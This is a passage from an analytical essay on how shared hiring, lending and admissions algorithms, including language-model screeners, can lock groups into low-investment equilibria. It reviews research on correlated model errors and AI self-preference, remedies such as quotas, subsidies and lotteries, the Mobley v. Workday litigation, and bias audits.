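In the running example, a gatekeeper needed about 14% of openings to lift a market out of the low-investment equilibrium, and about 86% to push one into it. Workday's share of the largest companies lies between the two, even if we assume that all its customers among them use the same scoring in the same way. But national shares of companies are a poor guide to the nineteen-year-old's town, where eight of the ten firms use one program. A few large warehouses or hospitals can make up most of a local job market.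 Checking condition 1 would require knowing which scoring features each local employer has switched on, and for which openings.

### Lending and education

Lenders use more shared data than employers do, as the earlier examples of FICO scores and Fannie Mae's underwriting system showed. Three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect the repayment records used to calculate FICO scores.

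Lending differs from the pymetrics games in two relevant ways. A borrower can raise her score by repaying on time, and credit bureaus reduce the problem of selective feedback. If one lender accepts a borrower and she repays, other lenders can see it, including those that rejected her. But someone whom every lender rejects can't build a record of repaying loans, so she stays hard to judge.

US colleges also share a good deal of data. Many accept the same application form, through the Common App, and scores from the same two tests, the SAT and the ACT. Each college still decides for itself how to use them. Applicants can study for the tests, and a shared test that rewards study may give a pupil more reason to work than separate judgments she can't predict.

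Even models for the same task can disagree about individual applicants. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, compared two models with almost identical average scores, 5.4822 and 5.4821. For some applicants, the two models' scores differed by three or more deciles, so one model might place a person in the middle of the field and the other near the top. Two colleges using such models could give the same applicant different answers.

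Schools also use software to flag pupils who seem likely to drop out. A flag is meant to bring extra help rather than rejection, but it could still help make the prediction come true if teachers expected less of flagged pupils or steered them away from harder courses.

### From one market to another

The three markets share some information about individuals. US employers may check an applicant's credit report with her permission, although some states restrict this and the report they get does not include a credit score. A missed payment can therefore count against her with both a bank and an employer. But the information they share is her own record, not a belief about her group.

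Decisions in one market can also make low expectations in another come true, even if the two share no data. Suppose lenders expect little of the nineteen-year-old's neighbourhood and refuse to lend her the $2,000 for the bookkeeping course. She can't take the course, so employers find her unqualified. If she then earns less and falls behind on her bills, the lenders' opinion looks correct too. Using separate algorithms at the bank and the employer would not prevent this.

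Language models could connect the markets more directly, since a few companies' models can run inside products for employers, lenders and schools. Outsiders can't easily tell how common this is, because a product's name may not reveal which model it uses. Researchers have instead tested how similar the models' judgments are.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. In one set of 71 models, the two picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been guessing. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. As models improve, employers' verdicts may therefore become more alike, even if the employers use different suppliers.

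The résumé evidence in the same study is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then compared some of these ratings with ones they had made by hand. The differences between the models' ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. But both models are compared with the same human rating, so an error in that rating shifts both differences in the same direction. If the human and the models were equally error-prone and all their errors were independent, the correlation would still be 0.5.

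In the study's simulated job market, firms still shut out many more applicants when they all used a single model than when they used the latest models from several companies. Using the latest models from several companies gave results close to those of choosing models at random.

Legal questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Hedden and Raghavan propose combining several judgments of each applicant, which helps if the judges make different mistakes. These results are a problem for that proposal because language models may make the same mistakes.

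For forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. The gap may partly reflect different questions, since a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Agreement can also rise because models get better at the task. Bone and colleagues found that the share of candidates rejected by at least nine of the ten models rose from 5.6% to 17.3% after further training. If each model had decided by coin toss, about 1% of candidates would have been rejected that often. Most of the increase came from agreement on things other than race, sex and age. How well a candidate's job titles, degree and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before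 the training and 16.5% after.

This supports the objection to the pymetrics comparison, because good screeners will agree about candidates who fit badly. It also means that the reward for training can grow even as more candidates are rejected everywhere. If ten models all respond more strongly to relevant skills, acquiring those skills improves a candidate's chances with ten employers.

After the training, at least nine models rejected 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones. If employers widely used models that share this preference against older candidates, a fifty-year-old would have less reason than a younger person to pay for a course, because learning new skills wouldn't change her graduation date.

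### Models that disagree, sometimes with themselves

Other tests found much less agreement. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models disagreed on the final verdict for 39% of résumés. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts.

The instructions and set-up around a model also affect how often verdicts agree. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) used language models to sort research papers, which is only a rough parallel to sorting people. Two runs of GPT-5.4 under the same conditions agreed on 91.7% of the papers. When the researchers fed it the papers in a different way, agreement fell to 82.5%. With Gemini 3, agreement after a similar change was only 62.4%. A human reviewer agreed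 with a team of humans on 72.8%.

In the earlier example with two applications, the low equilibrium survived only if the second test repeated the first result more than about 71% of the time. Because independent tests also agree sometimes by chance, this threshold corresponds to a qualified person getting the same result from both tests about 86% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with itself more often than that when nothing changed, but less often when the set-up changed. Employers that buy the same model but write their own instructions might therefore give applicants enough of a second chance to weaken the trap, although nobody has measured this with real applications.

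Random variation is a poor way to give qualified people a second chance. It gives one to unqualified people too, and an employer that noticed the variation would probably want to remove it.

### Writing for the machine

Applicants now use language models to write résumés, and employers use them to screen résumés. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written résumés from before such tools were common and had several models write versions with the same content. Each model then chose between its own version and the human one. Most of them strongly preferred their own, with a self-preference of 67% to 82% among the major models.

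That figure, as Xu and colleagues define it, is the gap between the rate at which a model selects its own résumés and the rate at which it selects the others. In a simple choice between two equally good versions, a gap of 67 points would mean that the model picks its own about 84 times in 100. Preferences were less consistent when models compared their own versions with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own over those of two other models, but GPT-4o did not consistently prefer its own.

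In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The difference was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Xu and colleagues reduced the model's preference for its own résumés by 17% to 63% with two simple measures, telling the model to ignore who wrote the résumé and letting smaller models vote alongside it.

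In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, then had nine of those models score them. The nine ranked the candidates almost identically, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92. Part of this agreement comes from the design, since half of the candidates for each job were clearly a closer match than the other half. The nine agreed less about which model wrote best, with a correlation of 0.63 when they saw only the letter and 0.27 when they also saw the CV.

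Applicants could still miss out on an interview because of the writing tool they used. In the worst case, the stronger candidates used a small free model that runs on a home computer, and the weaker ones used one of the models whose letters did best. About two of the 25 strong candidates then lost their places because of which model wrote their letters, in addition to about two who would have lost them through ordinary variation in the scores. In practice, the people with weaker tools may be those who can't pay for better ones.

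The scoring models gave the highest scores to letters that closely matched the wording of the job advertisement, followed by letters that were easy to read. When the models were also given the CV, they weighted a letter's match to the CV as heavily as its match to the advertisement. This is mildly reassuring, because a letter that has to fit the CV leaves less room for invention. But applicants can easily copy an advertisement's wording, and Privacy International found that generic AI-written CVs scored above human-written ones even when the AI-written CVs left out obvious information.

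A screener's preference for AI writing can make a low-investment equilibrium worse for people who write their own résumés. Suppose the members of one group write their own, and the screener downgrades half of their passes to unclear. Qualified people in the group then pass 20% of the time instead of 40%. Under the strict standard, training is worth only 20, so 20% of the group invest, half as many as before. Under the lenient standard nothing changes, because employers hire people with unclear results anyway, so the preference does the most harm to a group that employers already distrust.

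The group's members could pass again by using the same writing tools as everyone else, which costs far less than a bookkeeping course. But if the tools also make untrained people look better, employers have less information about who is trained. According to Pagan and colleagues, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used Freelancer.com data in *Making Talk Cheap* to estimate that high-ability workers get hired 19% less often when AI makes written applications uninformative. If the same happened to trained bookkeepers, the course would lose part of its value for every group, including those that employers think well of.

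## What could break a self-fulfilling belief

In the running example, 40% of the group trains under the strict standard, and employers become lenient once the share passes about 45%. A remedy therefore only has to add about six points and last long enough for employers to notice, because the lenient standard then raises the share to 80%. Several remedies can do this in theory, but some can also push the share below 40%. Which way the share moves often depends on details such as the size of the group or who receives a payment.

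### Quotas

The simplest rule that Coate and Loury considered would make employers treat applicants with the same test results equally, whatever their group. Both groups would then have the same reason to train. They set this rule aside because, to enforce it, a regulator would have to see everything the employer saw, including the interview. They studied a quota instead, which is much easier to check.

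Their patronizing equilibrium, in which only 20% of the group trains, develops in steps. Employers accept 84% of the favoured group, so the quota makes them accept 84% of the other group too. With 40% of that group qualified, they have to take everyone with an unclear result and two thirds of those who fail. Untrained people now have a good chance of being hired, so training is worth 27 instead of 40, and only 27% of the group trains. Employers then have to accept even more people who fail, and the qualified share drops to 22% before settling at 20%. If the government lifts the quota, employers return to the strict standard and the qualified share returns to 40%.

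Whether this happens depends on the size of the disadvantaged group, because employers can also meet a quota by accepting fewer people from the favoured group. An employer loses 0.73 on average by rejecting a favoured applicant with an unclear result, and 2.5 by accepting someone who failed. But if the disadvantaged group is small, accepting a few people who failed closes the same gap as rejecting many favoured applicants. By Coate and Loury's formula, employers in the running example accept people who failed only if the disadvantaged group makes up less than about 23% of applicants.

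With a larger group, employers accept unclear results but nothing worse. Training is then worth 80 and the quota works, although the favoured group does worse at first. If the groups are equal in size, the qualified share of the favoured group falls to about 55% before both groups settle at 80%.

A shared screener could make a quota riskier for this reason. Suppose a group makes up 40% of applicants in one town but 10% of everyone a national supplier screens. A quota that each local employer had to meet would bring the group to 80%. If the supplier only had to balance acceptances across all its clients, it would lose least by accepting people who failed, and the group would end up at 20%.

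Quotas have done less damage in laboratory experiments than the model predicts. Feltovich and colleagues found no clear harm to training. An earlier experiment by Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), reported in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the good outcome, but where the model predicted the patronizing outcome, participants trained more than it predicted.

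### When employers have to invest too

The running example assumes that a job is worth the same wherever a person gets it. *Complementary Bias* (Craig and Fryer, 2017) drops this assumption. In its model, employers also decide whether to invest, for example in flexible hours or support for minority staff, and workers see only imperfect signs of this investment before choosing whether to apply. A group can be stuck because employers doubt its skills, because its members doubt that employers will treat them well, or both.

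A rule that employers make offers to equal shares of each group's applicants can fail completely when nobody in one group applies. Employers then follow the rule without making that group any offers, and its members may go on neither training nor applying indefinitely. The rule can even create this situation. Employers who expect to lose money on the extra people they must accept have less reason to make their workplaces attractive to the group, and its members may then stop applying.

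A quota for actual hires closes that loophole, but an employer that cannot attract anyone from the group can then comply only by hiring nobody from the other group. Craig and Fryer also prove that in some markets such a quota leads employers to lower the standard so far that nobody in the group trains. The quota works reliably in one special case, where workers can easily see which employers have invested and employers' tests reveal little about who has trained.

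Craig and Fryer show more generally that no policy aimed at a single decision reliably moves every market to the better equilibrium. Workers decide whether to train and whether to apply, and employers decide whether to invest and whom to hire. A reliable policy has to change at least two of these decisions, and changing workers' training and employers' investment together works fastest.

Craig and Fryer find some support in job training programs. Year Up, which trains disadvantaged young Americans with the help of employers and then places them in internships, raised earnings by 30% over two years in a randomized trial. WorkAdvance, which also involves employers closely, raised them by 14%. The average gain across 207 other programs was 9.3%. They call this evidence preliminary, which is right because the programs differ in many ways besides employer involvement.

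A software supplier could change the hiring standard at all its clients at once, but it couldn't improve their workplaces. If the nineteen-year-old expected the eight firms to treat her badly after hiring her, a more lenient program would not by itself make the bookkeeping course worthwhile.

### Accepting equal shares of the qualified

Another possible rule would require employers to accept the same share of qualified people from each group. Computer scientists call this "equal opportunity". Employers in the running example don't meet it, because they accept every qualified person in the favoured group and 40% of the qualified people in the other group. In Zhu (2024), *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, this rule ends statistical discrimination in a version of Coate and Loury's model where a program supplies the employer's beliefs.

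The proof depends on how employers comply. To accept a given share of a group's qualified people at the lowest cost, an employer sets a cutoff and accepts everyone who scores above it. If the test works equally well for both groups, accepting equal shares of their qualified people requires the same cutoff for both, which gives both groups the same reason to train. In the running example, nobody who fails the test is qualified, so accepting people who fail, as employers do under a quota, wouldn't help them comply.

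Employers still choose which common cutoff to use. If they accept unclear results from both groups, they gain on the favoured group and lose a little on the other. Unless the disadvantaged group makes up more than about 86% of applicants, the gains are larger, so employers become lenient towards everyone and both groups reach 80%. Above that share, employers become strict towards everyone and the favoured group falls to 40%.

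The rule therefore allows both groups to be in the low-investment equilibrium. Zhu defines an outcome as fair if both groups face the same standard, and proves that the rule removes every unfair equilibrium and keeps every fair one. By this definition, the outcome is fair when both groups face the same strict standard and 40% of each group is qualified. If a shared program were strict towards a whole town, the equal opportunity rule would not change that.

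Selective feedback also makes it hard to know what share of qualified people a program accepts. Zhu calculates this share from the program's own estimates for everyone, but these may be biased, and the equal opportunity rule can then fail. He proposes a second rule that copes better, in which the program estimates each applicant's chance of being qualified twice, once as if they belonged to each group, and averages the two estimates with fixed weights. An unclear result means a 92% chance of being qualified in the favoured group and a 67% chance in the other, so with equal weights everyone with an unclear result gets about 79%. In a revised version with the same title (2025), Zhu calls this a common identity and shows that it largely withstands several kinds of bias in the training data.

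Hiding group membership from the program isn't enough to achieve this. In Zhu's example, a referee describes applicants as either "wonderful" or "bad". The words might reflect real differences in ability, or the referee might use them as code for the two groups. With group membership removed from the data, the two cases can look identical, and Zhu proves that no rule can then be guaranteed to treat both correctly. So regulators who want the program to ignore race would have to let someone record applicants' race.

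Zhu has no field evidence, but his argument suggests an advantage of shared screening. A regulator can run a program on any application and see its estimate, whereas nobody can inspect what hundreds of managers believe about a group. The regulator could therefore enforce the rule that Coate and Loury considered impossible to enforce, at least for the part of the decision that the software makes.

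### Paying people to train, or insuring them

Money can also close the six-point gap. In the running example, where the job is worth 100 to an applicant and a good hire is worth 1 to an employer, the smallest payments that work are:

| Payment | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Grant to everyone in the group who trains | about 6 |
| Bonus to everyone in the group who gets the job | about 14 |
| Compensation for everyone in the group whom employers reject after an unclear result | about 14 |
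| Subsidy to employers for each person they hire from the group | about 0.17 |

Any of these would move the group past the break-even point, and the government could then withdraw the money. Smaller payments to applicants would raise training a little, but training would fall back to 40% once the payments stopped.

A grant is the most direct option, but Coate and Loury rule it out because an outsider can't see how hard someone studied. That is less of a problem for a bookkeeping course that awards a certificate. But if the government can check the certificate, employers could too, and a screening program that recognized it might make the grant unnecessary.

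Coate and Loury prefer bonuses for workers to subsidies for employers. A bonus makes training more attractive whatever the hiring standard, while an employer subsidy works by lowering the standard and can lower it too far. In the running example, a subsidy above 2.5 would make employers hire everyone, and nobody would train. The range of safe subsidies is wide here because the test has only three results. Coate and Loury show that with finer scores, there may be no employer subsidy that removes the stereotype. Dianat and colleagues also subsidized employers, and the effect faded as soon as the subsidies ended.

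Bonuses for being hired fail if employers hire nobody from the group, since no one in it can expect to receive one. Compensation for rejected people would still work. This is the worker's half of what Craig and Fryer call investment insurance. A public body looks at similar evidence and pays people who were turned down by employers but whom it considers qualified. In the full proposal, employers get a similar guarantee for their own investments.

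If the compensation were worth as much as the job, training would be worth 80 even under the strict standard. Then 80% of the group would train, employers would become lenient, and nobody would be left to compensate. If employers took one round to notice, the government would have to pay 52 of every 100 applicants in that round. Year Up does something similar by hiring any student who finishes the training without getting an internship.

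A shared score would make this insurance easier to run, because one result would determine whether a person qualified. The supplier could offer to refund the nineteen-year-old's $2,000 if she took the course, got an unclear result and was turned down. But the insurance depends on untrained people rarely getting unclear results. If untrained people used AI to get unclear results as often as trained people do, both groups would receive compensation equally often, and it would add nothing to the reward for training.

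### Random acceptance

Accepting some people at random can weaken the effect of a shared program, depending on who enters the lottery. If employers announce that they will accept a fifth of the people with unclear results, training is worth 48 and the group escapes the self-fulfilling belief. If they accept a fifth of everyone they would otherwise reject, including people who fail, training is worth only 32. The wider lottery makes training less useful because it gives every untrained person a 20% chance of the job.

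| Share accepted by lottery | Lottery among unclear results | Lottery among everyone rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 10% | 44 | 36 |
| 20% | 48 | 32 |
| 50% | 60 | 20 |

*The table gives the value of training to an applicant, which is also the percentage of the group that trains.*

The wider lottery is better at correcting a false belief because it shows employers how all kinds of rejected people perform, including those the program wrongly rejected with high confidence. The narrow lottery can't reveal that some people who "fail" are qualified. An employer that doubts both its test and its estimate of the group might therefore use a small wide lottery to check the test and a larger narrow one to encourage training.

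The exploring program in *Hiring as Exploration* is closer to the narrow lottery, but its choices were simulated and not announced to applicants, so the study doesn't test whether an announced lottery would lead more people to train. As with other trial hires, a large supplier would learn more from either lottery than a single employer would, but the supplier's clients would bear the cost.

### More screeners, or a second test

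Applying to two employers with separate tests would take the group from 40% to 64%, as long as people can afford the second application.

Giving applicants the right to a second test could work better. If everyone with an unclear result could take a fresh test with the same employer, the outcome would be the same as when one screener combines two tests, and 96% of the group would train. At the start, only about 36 of every 100 applicants would need the extra test.

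That would cost less than testing everyone twice, and it doesn't require breaking up the supplier. But the second test must produce new evidence, which it can't do if the supplier reuses one set of game results for 330 days, as pymetrics did. Competing suppliers may not add much variety either if their language models make the same errors.

### A promise made in advance

A gatekeeper could also promise to be lenient. In the nineteen-year-old's town, the program covers eight of the ten firms. If openings are spread evenly across the firms and everyone believes the promise, training is worth 72. Once 72% of the group has trained, the other two firms gain by becoming lenient too, and the share who train rises to 80%.

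The eight firms could become lenient without giving up profit. If they switched at once, their profit would fall from 0.16 to 0.10 per applicant until the first people finished the course. They could instead announce that the new standard will start in a year, when those people apply. By then, leniency would earn them 0.58 per applicant and strictness 0.29, so they would have no reason to break their word. It would be hard to get people to believe the announcement, though, because the firms' program has rejected nearly everyone they know.

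A small employer's promise would barely change the value of training, so this is the clearest case in which concentration helps.

The wording of the promise also matters. A promise to give applicants with unclear results the benefit of the doubt rewards training, while a promise of a certain number of jobs for the neighbourhood works more like a quota. In Chile, guaranteed college places led pupils to work less, partly because many overestimated their position. It would therefore help if the supplier told people both the new standard and how much the course improves their chances.

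### Mobley v. Workday

None of these remedies is a legal duty, and US courts are still deciding who is responsible for what hiring software does. In the main case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him, as Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*. He argues largely that the software had a disparate impact by race, age and disability, meaning that it excluded protected groups at higher rates, whether or not anyone intended it. According to Law and the Workplace, he argues that Workday is liable as the employers' agent, not as his prospective employer. The court let that theory proceed in July 2024.

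In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed people aged 40 or over to join the age claim together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar for this was low. More than 15,000 people have since joined. An amended complaint in March 2026, reported by HR Dive, alleges that the tools also used signs of disability, such as medical leave and gaps in employment. If so, part of an applicant's score depends on things that taking a course cannot change. In June 2026, the judge let the claims under California law stand because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

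Workday filed its latest replies on November 10, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each customer turns on and configures the disputed features, and that each employer's recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. It wants the judge to refuse class status for the wider claims, which could cover millions of applicants, and to split up the age group. The hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027.

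Employers that use Workday may not all share the same screening. In its filing, Workday divides the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations into 112 that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Applicants reported the same rejections or silence from both groups. If this is right, fewer than one in five of these customers used the features, and being rejected by many of them doesn't show that one program was responsible. Workday is the defendant, though, and the court has made no finding on these arguments.

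The dispute over responsibility matters because a single employer usually can't end a self-fulfilling belief. If only employers are liable, the law puts pressure on firms that each have a small share of openings. A supplier that sets the standard for many of them could change the value of training, but Workday argues that its customers set the standard. The supplier and its customers could each set part of it, since the supplier may build the score while each customer chooses the cutoff.

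A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### What an audit would measure

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. The audit compares selection rates, or rates of high scores, by sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' rates. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, although Mills notes that the state comptroller criticized the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit.

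An audit of selection rates would reveal some low-investment equilibria and miss others. The table applies this audit to four outcomes of the running example. US regulators compare the ratio in the table with four fifths.

| Outcome | Acceptance rate, groups A and B | Ratio | Value of training, groups A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faces a lenient standard, B a strict one | 84%, 16% | 0.19 | 80, 40 |
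| Both face a strict standard | 16%, 16% | 1.00 | 40, 40 |
| A quota has produced a patronizing equilibrium | 84%, 84% | 1.00 | 80, 20 |
| Both face a lenient standard | 84%, 84% | 1.00 | 80, 80 |

An audit would easily catch the first outcome, but it would give the other three the same perfect ratio, even though 40%, 20% and 80% of group B train in them.

Even in the first case, a finding of disparate impact might not change the standard. US law lets an employer defend a practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. In a low-investment equilibrium, the employer's estimate is accurate, so a study of current applicants would support it. A challenger could propose a lenient standard as a less discriminatory alternative, but on current applicants that standard earns 0.10 instead of 0.16, and its advantage appears only after more people have trained. An employer that openly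 used a different cutoff for each race would break the law anyway, but a program can produce much the same result by using postcodes or schools.

An auditor could measure the reward for training directly by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the bookkeeping certificate and recording how much the certificate raises each group's acceptance rate. This would expose the patronizing equilibrium, where training adds 20 points to one group's acceptance rate and 80 to the other's. In the second row, the reward is the same for both groups, so the test would not show that both could do better. To show that, the auditor would also have to test a more lenient cutoff and calculate how many more people it would encourage to train.

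Outsiders often can't do even the simpler audit. According to Law360, the judge in the Workday case ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the company's own bias tests, so the plaintiffs cannot see them.

The European Union's AI Act treats software for hiring, credit scoring and education as high-risk. Its rules for these uses include requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027. The rules may lead developers to examine their data for bias, but complete and accurate records of a group in a low-investment equilibrium would still show that 40% of it is qualified.

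US federal policy has moved away from disparate impact. The federal employment regulator had supported Mobley, citing guidance on AI that Bloomberg Government says was later deleted. Then, in April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order did not repeal the statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue, but they usually learn about selection rates only after a long fight over evidence. They are even less likely to learn whether a screening program has discouraged people from training.

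### A screen for degrees

The same problem can arise for a group that discrimination law doesn't name. *Algorithmic Credentialism* (Blair and Guo, 2026) examines hiring programs that learn from past records to treat a bachelor's degree as a sign of skill, and so reject people who learned their skills in other ways. Blair and Guo argue that such programs make the problem look like the worker's when it lies in the design of the selection system.

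Suppose the program at the eight firms rejects everyone without a degree, and the nineteen-year-old can't afford to get one. The bookkeeping course can help her only at the other two firms. Even if both are lenient, the course is worth 16, so 16% of people without degrees take it. That is too few for the two firms to remain lenient. Once they become strict, the course is worth 8 and 8% take it. The program's records would then match its built-in assumption that people without degrees rarely know bookkeeping.

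People without degrees are not a protected group in US law, but Blair and Guo argue that existing law still applies if the screen has a disparate impact on a protected group, such as a racial group with fewer graduates. The employer would then have to show that the degree requirement is related to the job, and hiring by skills would be the less discriminatory alternative. They add that AI weakens the old argument for degree requirements, because software can compare applicants on many skills at little cost.

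That alternative would partly help in the nineteen-year-old's town. If all ten firms replaced the degree requirement with the test from the running example and kept a strict standard, the course would be worth 40, and 40% of people without degrees would take it. To raise that share to 80%, the firms would also have to accept unclear results.
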